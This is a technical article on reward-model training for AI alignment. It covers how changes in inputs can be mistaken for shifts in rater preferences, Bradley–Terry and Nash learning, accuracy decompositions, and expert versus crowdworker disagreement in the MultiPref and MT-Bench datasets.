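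Results from Zeng and colleagues allow a rough comparison between adding a better description of the context and adding new labels. Their models used data from one US state to predict whether people in another had public health insurance. Adding a text about each state's economy raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 1.4 points on average and by 1.7 points in the 500 hardest of 2,550 pairs of states. Fine-tuning on 32 labelled people from the new state raised performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 hardest pairs. Fine-tuning helped most where the relation between inputs and labels had changed most. The models were tested on tables of census data, not preferences, but the results suggest that a few labels from the new population help more than a description of it when the shift is large.

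Often the developers don't have the description either. Two raters may read the same instructions differently and judge by different objectives without anyone recording it. Recording the context is also not enough if it never varies separately from the prompts. In HelpSteer3, for instance, the two firms never judged the same kinds of prompt, so adding the rater's firm to the input would not have separated the firms' effect from that of the prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends that developers deliberately vary the relevant factors when they collect comparisons, though its own experiments assumed that each user's objectives were known.

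Siththaranjan and colleagues detect unrecorded context with distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on helpfulness labels, and 77% when it trained only on harmlessness labels. The figure fell to 53% when it trained on both kinds without being told which was which.

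The ranges also helped with jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 13.4% for another version of the new method, which scored each response near the bottom of its range.

But a wide range shows only that something unseen matters, not which raters hold which view or what a new group would choose. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that giving each response a separate range ignores the fact that one person makes many choices. They instead search for a set of complete reward functions that should include one suited to each group, without knowing who belongs to which group. To find the right one for a new user, developers would still need some of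 that user's choices.

Cases that no available rater can judge are harder still. Developers can add an input that records whether the rater knew if a proof was valid, but every training example will then have the value "no", and nobody can supply a label for "yes". The move from "no" to "yes" can be called a covariate shift, but the training and target distributions don't share support, so weighting can't correct it.

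### How training combines raters who disagree

When raters disagree and the reward model gives each response a single score, a change in responses and a change in raters don't have separate effects. The objection assumes at least that they do, so that we can choose which name to use.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on mixed raters ranks responses by their Borda count, which here is the average probability that a response wins against the others. At the best fit, no small change to any one score can reduce the loss, which implies that each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores put the responses in the same order as the Borda counts.

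The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give every response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, state it for any distribution $D$ of responses from which the compared pairs come:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

In this form, the count depends on the raters through $P$ and on the responses through $D$. Changing either can change the ranking.

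Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses a over b over c, and the other 40% rank them b over c over a. Then a beats b in 60% of comparisons and beats c in 60%, while b always beats c. The average win rates depend on which pairs the raters see:

| Response | Pairs from {a, b} | Pairs from {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | 70% |
| c | not shown | 20% |

A reward model trained on pairs from {a, b} ranks a first. One trained equally on all three pairs ranks b first, about 0.31 points ahead of a, and predicts that raters will choose b over a 58% of the time, although they still do so only 40% of the time. The learned preference reversed because the responses changed, while the raters stayed the same. If the developers draw both responses in each pair independently from $D$, the order reverses once c makes up more than a fifth of the responses.

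The reversal lowers accuracy. The order b, a, c matches 66.7% of the labels on the three pairs, while a, b, c would match 73.3%. This can happen because training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss rather than the number of errors.

When raters disagree with one another and the reward model gives each response a single score, a pure covariate shift can look like a preference shift. Suppose a developer retrains the model every few months on new responses, with the same raters. The spring responses are a and b, and by autumn the policy also produces c. The spring model ranks a above b, which matches 60% of the labels for that pair, while the autumn model ranks b above a, which matches 40%. Someone who saw only the two models would probably conclude that the raters had changed their minds. But if the same raters compared a and b again, 60% would still choose a.

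In the example, everyone ranks c directly after b, as they might if c were a slightly clumsier version of b. Halpern and colleagues expect such near-duplicates to be common, because language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows, in theory and in an experiment with neural networks, that standard training is sensitive to near-duplicates. Its remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others, which works when the responses are so similar that raters hardly distinguish them. But in the example, all the raters prefer b to c. Even if b and c shared the weight of one response, c would have a quarter of the total weight and b would still rank first.

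### When the responses don't matter

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains when this can happen. Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often raters compare it. The weights make no difference if the reward model is well specified. A misspecified model can't match all the true probabilities, so training fits common pairs at the expense of rare ones.

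A larger network can't fix this when the cause is disagreement between raters, because it still gives each response only one score. Even if each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the combined choices of raters who score responses differently generally don't.

Disagreement alone doesn't cause reversals, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every response's utility, the learned order still matches the order of average utility, under mild conditions on the noise. The response with the higher average utility is then at least as likely as the other to beat any given rival, so changing the mix of rivals can't reverse their order. Reversals require raters who differ systematically, as the two groups in the example do. How often reversals occur in practice depends on how common such differences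 are, which can't be determined from the theorem.

### Does Nash learning avoid the problem?

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose replacing the single score with a preference model, which takes both responses at once and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats in these comparisons, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. They argue that a reward model depends on the distribution of responses it was trained on, while a preference model "essentially does not".

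The first half of this claim is a theorem. If Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce the preferences exactly, fitting them to some other distribution over the same responses gives different scores. The example supports the second half. A preference model trained on {a, b} learns that a beats b 60% of the time, and adding c to the data doesn't change that estimate. The Nash policy always answers a, with or without c, because a majority prefers a to each alternative.

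Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the independence is exact only for a perfect model with unlimited data. A real preference model will be less accurate on pairs that are rare in training, and it learns nothing directly about responses that never appear. They expect, as a general matter, that such a model will depend much less on the data. Their summarisation experiments illustrate the method but don't test this expectation, and they say the results are not a fair comparison with RLHF.

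The policy can also depend on which responses are available, even when the pairwise probabilities don't. In another of their examples, three equally common types of person each have a consistent ranking, but y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each by two to one. With all three responses available, the Nash policy gives each one a third of the time. Without y₃, it always gives y₁. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of a response don't affect the solution but near-copies can, however close they are.

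*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) provides the best theoretical support for the Nash approach. It examines how far average utility can fall short of the best achievable when users differ. If $\beta$ measures how strongly each user's choices follow their utilities, then for large $\beta$ the best policy has at most about $\beta/2$ times the average utility of the policy that Nash learning finds, however the developers sample the pairs. For RLHF the ratio can be at least about $\beta$, and if the policy must stay close to its starting point, the ratio can grow exponentially in $\beta$ or without limit, depending on the sampling.

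These results all concern a fixed population. The probability a preference model learns is still an average over $z$. If the two groups in the example swap sizes, b beats a in 60% of comparisons, and the old estimate is as wrong for a preference model as for a reward model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) observes that the welfare guarantee for Nash learning doesn't extend to subgroups of users. In the example, the Nash policy gives everyone response a, which 40% of the raters rank last. Nash learning can prevent a change in responses from looking like a change in preferences, but if those 40% become the main users, the preference shift is real, and the developers need to know what that group prefers.

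## Why experiments with fixed labels cannot measure preference shift

Developers can learn what a new group of users prefers only by collecting that group's choices, and the controlled experiments behind the coverage view don't do this. LeVine and colleagues translated summaries but kept the original labels, and Gao and colleagues had one gold model label everything. Fixed-label experiments like these are a good way to measure the effect of new inputs, but even large, careful ones can't measure the effect of new raters.

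### Two worlds with the same result

In two hypothetical worlds, a stable world and a changed world, a developer collects the same prompts and responses, gets the same labels from the same raters, and trains the same reward model. After launch, users in both worlds send the same prompts and receive the same responses. The only difference is that users in the stable world would label those responses as the raters would, while users in the changed world would reverse some of the raters' choices.

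The developer runs a fixed-label experiment, changing the inputs in any way, and calculates pairwise accuracy against the raters' labels. The result depends on the training data, the training procedure, the test inputs and the raters' labelling rule. These are the same in both worlds, so the result has the same probability distribution in both.

Let $T$ be the result and $g(T)$ any estimate, based on it, of how much accuracy the reward model loses because users label differently from raters. The true loss is 0 in the stable world and some amount $\delta$ in the changed one. For every value of $T$,

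$$|g(T) - 0| + |g(T) - \delta| \ge |\delta|,$$

so in at least one of the worlds the estimate is wrong by $|\delta|/2$ or more on average. The size of the test set doesn't appear in the inequality. Trying only to detect a change, without measuring it, is no easier. A test that gives a false alarm in 5% of runs in the stable world also gives an alarm in 5% of runs in the changed world, and so misses the change 95% of the time.

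In the opening example, reversing the mix of easy and hard inputs lowered accuracy from 84% to 66% by the old raters' labels. If users in the changed world also reverse a random 10% of those labels, accuracy by their own labels is 62.8%, but the fixed-label experiment still gives 66%. If they instead rejected every response that the reward model ranked first, its accuracy for them would be zero.

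A fixed-label result can still put bounds on a reward model's accuracy for new users if we know how often they disagree with the raters. Each disagreement reverses one label, so it changes whether the model is correct on only one comparison. If users and raters disagree on at most 10% of comparisons, accuracy for the users must be within 10 points of the fixed-label figure of 66%, so between 56% and 76%. But measuring how often they disagree requires a relabelling experiment, in which both groups judge the same responses.

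A new population would usually type different prompts too, and the developer would notice. But those prompts don't show how the people who wrote them would choose between two answers, so the argument still holds if we give both worlds the same new prompts.

### Why unlabelled data do not help

Developers usually have plenty of unlabeled prompts and responses from real use. The methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs described earlier, such as the energy score, work on such data. They depend only on the inputs and the reward model, so they can detect a change in $P(X)$ but give the same readings in the two worlds.

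Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the training distribution of inputs and labels perfectly, and also the distribution of inputs in use, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in use only if our assumptions leave a single possible labelling rule.

The proof uses two labelling rules, A and B, that both fit everything we know, and constructs a classifier that is less accurate under A. Wherever the rules differ, the classifier predicts a label that is less probable under A than under B. Its error is then higher under A at each of those inputs, so the differences cannot cancel out. The same data are therefore compatible with two different accuracies. We can solve the problem by assuming that the old labelling rule still holds (covariate shift) and that the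 training data cover the new inputs. Every method of estimating accuracy without new labels needs some such assumption, whether or not its designers state it.

The theorem concerns arbitrary classifiers. For one reward model, two labeling rules could give the same accuracy, for instance if users reversed as many of the labels it matched as of the labels it missed. Developers couldn't know this without labels from the users.

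Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method for estimating accuracy in use. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test examples above the threshold equals the measured accuracy. The estimate is the share of new, unlabelled examples above the same threshold. On most of their image and text datasets, the estimates were off by less than 6 points on average. When the images showed subtypes of a category that were absent from training, the better version of the method was off by roughly 7 to 18 points.

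This success probably depends heavily on the labels staying fixed, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The model's average confidence, a simpler estimate, illustrates what would happen with preferences. If the reward model in the opening example is perfectly calibrated for the old raters, its average confidence on the reversed mix is 66%. That estimate is correct if preferences stay the same, but 3.2 points too high if they change.

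Two recent studies from finance tested the same detectors on both kinds of shift. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) pooled a model's predictions of its own errors over 10,000 small photographs. The pooled score detected corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.955. When Sanderink changed only the labels, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, which is chance. In the study's main application, a model that ranks US stocks, pooled error predictions separated the model's bad days from its good ones with an AUROC of about 0.55. An index built from the model's past results did better, with an AUROC of 0.72.

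In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) used records of 1.37 million loans to test four monitors, which tracked the borrowers' characteristics, the model's scores and two measures of the model's confidence. When Solozobov altered only the relation between borrowers' characteristics and outcomes, no monitor moved at all in any period. Solozobov recognises that this result confirms how the monitors work and is unsurprising, because none of them uses labels.

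A lender eventually gets the labels, when borrowers repay or default, though for consumer loans this can take one to three years. But most users of an AI assistant see a single response and never compare it with another, so their pairwise preferences remain unknown unless someone asks.

In practice the labelling rule and the inputs often change together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a detector can detect such mixed changes without labels, unlike a change in the rule alone. But the detector is responding to the change in the inputs, and it would raise the same alarm if the rule had stayed the same.

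The "concept shift score" in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* would not change if people simply relabelled familiar pictures, although its name could suggest that it measures such a change. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculate the score from an image's features and the classifier's weights, without labels from the new data, and use it to flag unfamiliar kinds of object. They consider it rare in images for $P(Y \mid X)$ to change without some change in $P(X)$, so they loosen the usual definition of concept shift to allow both to change.

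### Tests across datasets change everything at once

Researchers can introduce a new labelling rule by testing a reward model on a dataset that other people labelled. But the prompts and responses are new as well, so researchers make the opposite mistake if they attribute the drop to preferences. Such results are hard to interpret, as in the study by Le and colleagues, which uses "preference shift" for the whole gap between two datasets.

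Le and colleagues used three datasets on helpfulness (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons) and three on harmlessness (Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They mainly studied weak-to-strong learning, in which a large model learns from a smaller one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. For each dataset, they trained a small reward model on half the original labels, used it to relabel the other half, and trained a larger reward model on the relabeled half. They used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion.

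They then compared the larger model, the student, with its teacher. Let $A_m$ and $A_w$ be the pairwise accuracy of the student and the teacher, $S$ the dataset used in training, and $T$ another dataset of the same category. Their three main measures are

$$\text{home gain} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S),$$
$$\text{transfer gain} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T),$$
$$\text{net transfer} = \text{transfer gain} - \max\big(0,\; A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big),$$

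where the first letter in each bracket is the training dataset and the second the test dataset. Net transfer subtracts any loss at home, so a student gets no credit for doing better elsewhere by forgetting what its teacher knew.

With ordinary training on HelpSteer3, the Qwen student was 3.06 points less accurate than its teacher on HelpSteer3 and 0.17 points more accurate on UltraFeedback, a net transfer of −2.89. Le and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal representations move far from those of the original pretrained model. With ANCHOR, the student was 0.33 points more accurate than its teacher on HelpSteer3 and 4.69 points more accurate on UltraFeedback, but 2.61 points less accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this.

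The teacher's mistakes explain little of the difficulty in moving between datasets. Le and colleagues also trained the larger models directly on the original labels. Averaged over all the transfers, these models were 5.22 points less accurate than models trained on the test dataset's own labels. Learning from a small teacher added another 1.15 points with ordinary training and 0.23 with ANCHOR. For the larger Qwen model trained on original labels, the accuracies on the helpfulness datasets were:

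| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.2% | 58.4% | 71.9% |
| Anthropic | 65.4% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 69.7% | 63.0% | 77.4% |

The model trained on Anthropic's data was more accurate on UltraFeedback than on held-out comparisons from its own dataset, even though the prompts, the responses and the source of the labels were all new to it. UltraFeedback is probably easier to predict, perhaps because GPT-4 labels more consistently than people do. A change in accuracy between datasets therefore doesn't measure the size of the shift. Comparing models on the same test set makes more sense. On Anthropic's comparisons, training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic's own data lowers accuracy by 12.9 points.

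Those 12.9 points have at least two plausible explanations. The preferred responses in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens, against 56 in Anthropic's data, so a model trained on HelpSteer3 gets few examples as short as Anthropic's. The labelling also differed, since HelpSteer3 combines graded ratings from several people per comparison, while Anthropic collected binary choices. HelpSteer3 transfers better to UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, than to Anthropic's data, where people did. This does not show that the labeller matters little, because UltraFeedback's responses are also much closer in length to HelpSteer3's, at 275 tokens.

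Le and colleagues leave separating these factors to future work. More datasets of the same kind wouldn't separate them, since each would have its own prompts, responses and labels.

### Splitting the drop into three terms

Developers who have labels from both the old and the new raters can do better. The method of Cai and colleagues, which they applied to employment in West Virginia and Maryland, compares the two labelling rules on a mix of inputs that is common in both places. Let $P$ stand for training and $Q$ for use. Let $a_P(x)$ be the reward model's accuracy on inputs of type $x$ by the old raters' labels, and $a_Q(x)$ its accuracy by the new raters' labels. With $S$ as the shared mix of inputs, the change in accuracy is

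$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[a_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[a_P]}_{\text{old labels, training mix to shared mix}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[a_Q - a_P]}_{\text{shared mix, old labels to new}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[a_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[a_Q]}_{\text{new labels, shared mix to mix in use}}.$$

The left-hand term is large if the shared inputs are harder for the model than typical training inputs. Only the middle term measures the effect of preference shift on accuracy, because it changes the labels while keeping the inputs fixed. The right-hand term is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in use but rare in training.

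Cai and colleagues define the shared mix by

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of inputs in training and in use. This gives a type of input a large share only if it is common in both. To estimate it, they train a second classifier to guess which dataset an input came from, and give the most weight to training inputs that look as if they came from the new data, and vice versa.

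Suppose that both shifts from the opening example happen together. The mix goes from 80% easy inputs to 20%, and a new pool reverses a random 10% of the labels. For easy inputs, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.2/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16, and for hard inputs it gives 0.2 × 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8), which is also 0.16. The shared mix is therefore half easy and half hard:

| Inputs | Labels | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
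| 80% easy (training) | Old | 84% | |
| 50% easy (shared) | Old | 75% | −9 points |
| 50% easy (shared) | New | 70% | −5 points |
| 20% easy (in use) | New | 62.8% | −7.2 points |

The method attributes 16.2 points of the total 21.2-point fall to the change of inputs and 5 to the change of raters. A fixed-label experiment could measure the two accuracies based on old labels, but not the other two.

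Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose cause they knew. They created a change in the labelling rule by leaving education out of the West Virginia data. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland have more of it. The method attributed much of the fall in accuracy to the middle term, and adding education back raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. In another test, they trained a model mainly on people aged 25 or under. The method correctly attributed the fall in accuracy to the change in inputs, and reweighting the data raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%.

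The share attributed to each cause depends on which inputs we average over. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simpler two-term split, which changes the inputs completely before changing the labels. In the example, the inputs then account for 18 points (84% to 66%) and the raters for 3.2 (66% to 62.8%). If we changed the labels first, the raters would account for 6.8 points and the inputs for 14.4. So the new raters are responsible for 15%, 24% or 32% of the same drop, depending on the method. The shares differ because random reversals lower the model's accuracy by 8 points on easy inputs, where it was usually right, but by only 2 on hard ones. A developer who reports the effect of preference shift therefore has to state which mix of inputs it was averaged over.

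Singh and colleagues are mainly concerned that averages can hide large changes within subgroups. In their example, a hospital model's overall accuracy falls only from 85% to 83%, but its accuracy for some group of patients falls much further. Their method tests whether either kind of shift has caused an unacceptable loss in any sufficiently large subgroup. This matters for reward models because a new pool might agree with the model more often about code and less often about medical advice, and the two changes could cancel, leaving the middle term at zero.

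Even within one subgroup, the middle term doesn't show how many preferences changed. In the example, it was only 5 points although the new pool reversed 10% of the labels. Researchers should compare two pools' labels directly to find out how often they disagree.

### Where the decomposition stops

To compute the middle term, developers need inputs that occur in both datasets and labels from both rules. This overlap is hard to establish for text, because two datasets rarely contain the same prompt with the same pair of responses. Cai and colleagues address this by comparing a summary of each input, such as the features a neural network extracts from it. But a coarse summary omits some differences between the inputs, and the middle term then includes the effects of those differences. If we compared HelpSteer3 with Anthropic's data by topic alone, for instance, the difference in length would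 look like a difference in preferences. Adding length to the summary would leave little overlap between the datasets.

Cai and colleagues found a similar problem with satellite images. One training method meant to help models cope with new inputs makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart. As intended, the method reduced the loss attributed to the features' distribution, but it increased the loss attributed to the relation between features and labels. The resulting model was no more accurate on new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

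Unjudgeable cases are a more serious obstacle. Suppose that 40% of comparisons in use are unjudgeable and that none like them appear in training. Then $p(x)$ is zero for these comparisons, so $s(x)$ is zero too, and the middle term excludes them. Its value is the same whether raters would get all of them right or all of them wrong. Any effect they have on accuracy is counted in the right-hand term, which is labeled an input shift.

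Even that term requires labels for the unjudgeable comparisons, and its value depends on where the labels come from. In the earlier example of raters who trust a confident tone, the reward model matched all their labels on unjudgeable comparisons but ranked only 30% of them correctly. If these comparisons make up 40% of use, overall accuracy is 28 points higher when measured with the raters' labels than with correct ones.

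Adding comparisons that raters cannot judge to both datasets would create the missing overlap, but the labels would still be missing. The middle term would then be the difference between two pools of raters. It would be zero if both pools trusted confident answers equally, even if their shared rule were far from the target standard. Crossed designs, in which several groups judge the same comparisons under several conditions, can separate the effects of inputs and raters, but they also need at least one group that can tell which response is right.

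### How often the rule changes in tabular data

Where the overlap and the labels exist, researchers have applied the decomposition on a large scale. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used it on tables of census and traffic data, mostly moving models from one US state or city to another. They looked at 169 pairs of places between which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87% of these pairs, a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ explained over half of the fall, by their detailed count. (Their introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs in which it was the main cause.)

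When a model trained on taxi rides in New York was used in Bogotá, its accuracy fell by 16.1 points, and the method attributed the whole fall to changes in $P(Y \mid X)$. But when a model trained on data from 2010 was used to predict public health insurance in 2017, the method attributed only 13% of a 6.4-point fall to such changes. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets. It again finds that changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ are the most common kind of shift, and also that training methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones.

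The type of shift also affected how well a model's accuracy on the old data predicted its accuracy on the new data. When Liu and colleagues changed only the mix of ages, accuracy on the old data explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on the new data across many models. In the five settings where a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ caused most of the drop in accuracy, old accuracy explained between 4% and 51% of the variation. If reward models behave similarly, the one that scores highest on a fixed-label benchmark may not be the best choice for users whose judgments differ from the benchmark's labels.

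The 87% figure should not be applied to reward models. Like Zeng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues attribute the frequent changes in tabular data to missing variables. In language tasks, they expect the text to contain most of the information needed to predict the label, unless the labels are very noisy. That seems right for deciding whether a review is positive, but it is less convincing for preferences, which also depend on who is choosing. Raters with different backgrounds may still agree about most responses. An estimate for reward models has to come from cases in which different people labelled the same responses.

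## How often labels change when different people judge the same responses

Two public datasets, MultiPref and MT-Bench, can be used to estimate how often labels change, because in each of them two groups of people judged the same responses and the publishers kept every rater's answer. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the groups. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses from six language models, and two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses MultiPref to train reward models, the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field and 227 people did the labelling. In MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the two groups were the benchmark's own authors and experts recruited for the task.

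On 2,885 MultiPref pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. On 246 comparable MT-Bench items, the labels differed on 30.5% and the winners were opposite on 8.5%. Opposite winners matter most for reward models because researchers usually drop ties from training and testing. A model that perfectly reproduced the experts' choices would be wrong about the crowdworkers' choice on at least 9.2% of the 2,885 MultiPref pairs.

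### Why Jha left out most of the pairs

A pool of two has no majority when its members disagree, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of all MultiPref pairs. Using the whole dataset therefore requires a rule for labelling a split pool, and the rule can change the result more than the raters do:

| Label for a split pool | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
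| None (split pairs left out) | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A if either rater chose A, otherwise B | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B if either rater chose B, otherwise tie | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A if either rater chose A, otherwise tie | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

MultiPref's raters chose response B 1.78 times as often as response A. Counting a split pool as a vote for A therefore often conflicts with a second pool that agreed on B, which produces the 29.8%. When every split counts as a tie, two pools can choose opposite winners only if both are unanimous. The 2.5% in the second row comes from the same 265 or so pairs as the 9.2% in the first, but it is lower because it is a share of all 10,461 pairs.

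### How much of the difference is noise

Jha calls the 9.2% a lower bound because pairs on which both pools are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. But two people can agree by chance, so two small samples from a single population would also sometimes contradict each other.

Suppose that on every pair, each rater, expert or not, has a 65% chance of choosing the better-liked response, a 9% chance of choosing the other and a 26% chance of calling a tie. The 26% is the share of ties that *ResponseRank* reports for MultiPref. Two raters would then disagree on half of all pairs, as the experts did. Both pools would be unanimous on 25% of pairs, close to the actual 27.6%. On those pairs, the pools' labels would differ 26% of the time, even though the pools are identical by assumption. So chance alone could produce the 23.6% that Jha found.

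In this model, opposite winners would occur on only 2.8% of the unanimous pairs, well below 9.2%. But real pairs vary, and chance reversals are much more common on pairs that divide raters evenly. A better test would use the pairs on which two of the four raters chose each response. Four raters can split two against two in three ways, only one of which puts the experts on one side and the crowdworkers on the other. If the pools were interchangeable, about a third of these pairs would be reversals. Chance could therefore explain all 265 reversals if about 800 pairs, or 7.6% of MultiPref, split two against two. Jha doesn't report how many did, but 7.6% is plausible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found opposing choices on about 39% of MultiPref pairs, even after leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

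Comparing disagreement between pools with disagreement inside them removes the noise. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of two pools that would choose the first response in a pair, ignoring ties. Two people from different pools disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, and two people from the same pool with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average rate within pools from the rate between them gives

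$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2,$$

which is the square of the preference shift on that pair. A gap of 20 points between two pools adds only 4 points to a disagreement rate that may already be near 50%. The total rate of disagreement is therefore a poor guide to the size of the shift, and a small excess can hide a substantial one. MultiPref has the labels needed for this calculation, since each pair has two raters from each pool.

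Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement within a pool of raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs and recorded likely reasons for the disagreement, often more than one per pair. In the MultiPref sample, 38% of pairs involved the length of the responses, 20% their formatting, 20% an ambiguous prompt and 14% an error in a response. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, which is likely true of many pairs. However, they inferred the reasons from the text without asking the raters, and two responses can differ in length without that difference deciding anyone's choice.

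Having the same people judge the same responses again would separate stable tastes from passing ones. Passing tastes probably explain some of the disagreement, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their own answers within three days.

Removing contested pairs from a dataset can also make raters look more united than they were. Zhang, Wang and colleagues restored the pairs that the publishers of HelpSteer2 had removed for high disagreement, and the weighted kappa for the full set was 0.389. The weighted kappa for HelpSteer3 after cleaning was about 0.89. Reward model scores don't reliably identify contested pairs. Skywork, a public model, gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs where the raters agreed on a winner, and 76% on pairs where most of them had called a tie.

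### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, and the two pools of judges in MT-Bench also agreed on the order of its six models. A model's rank depends on its win rate over many comparisons, and labels that flip in its favour largely cancel those that flip against it. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the MultiPref win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points.

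Changes of that size can still reorder models that are close together. Jha estimates a 38% chance that the closest two models in MultiPref, which were 0.8 points apart, would swap. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples. Jha calculates that with ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, at least one would change rank 86% of the time, and with twenty it would be almost certain. The calculation assumes that the changes are independent and normally distributed, which is hard to check with six models. Public leaderboards often have dozens of models, many of them nearly tied, so a stable ranking of six models is weak evidence that leaderboard rankings are stable.

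The win rates are also the best evidence in MultiPref that the two pools differ by more than chance. If the six models appeared equally often, each took part in about 3,500 comparisons, and a rough calculation suggests that random disagreement would change its win rate by about one point. The actual changes had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The evidence is only moderate because the calculation treats the comparisons as independent. Each rater judged nearly 200 pairs on average, so a few raters with unusual tastes could have increased the changes.

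Jha suggests that using the labels to train a reward model is riskier than using them to rank models, because training uses the label of each pair, but Jha did not train one to test this. The effect would depend on which labels reverse. If the reversals were random, the reward model would learn smaller differences in score but would mostly put responses in the same order. If experts consistently favoured accuracy where crowdworkers favoured length, the reward model would learn a different rule, even if the reversals cancelled out across the six models.

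### Which pool language-model judges resemble

Many developers now use a language model in place of human raters. Jha tested three open-weight models as judges on samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. The differences were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points on pairs where the judge favoured the same response whichever order the two were shown in. Over all pairs, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of these were compatible with zero.

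The cause is unclear. Jha first attributed the gap to label noise, but withdrew this explanation because it implied that more consistent judges would have a larger gap, and the most consistent judge had the smallest. One untested possibility is that the judges' training relied mainly on crowdworkers' preferences.

Details of the procedure mattered more than the choice of pool. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the judges' choices on 24% to 45% of pairs. When Jha changed only one judge's answer format, the judge's new labels matched its old ones on just 47% of pairs. A developer who relabels data with a language model could easily mistake such effects for a difference in preferences.

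### Testing a reward model on unfamiliar labellers

OpenAI tested directly whether a reward model can predict the choices of new raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The researchers divided these labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out labellers with 69.6% accuracy.

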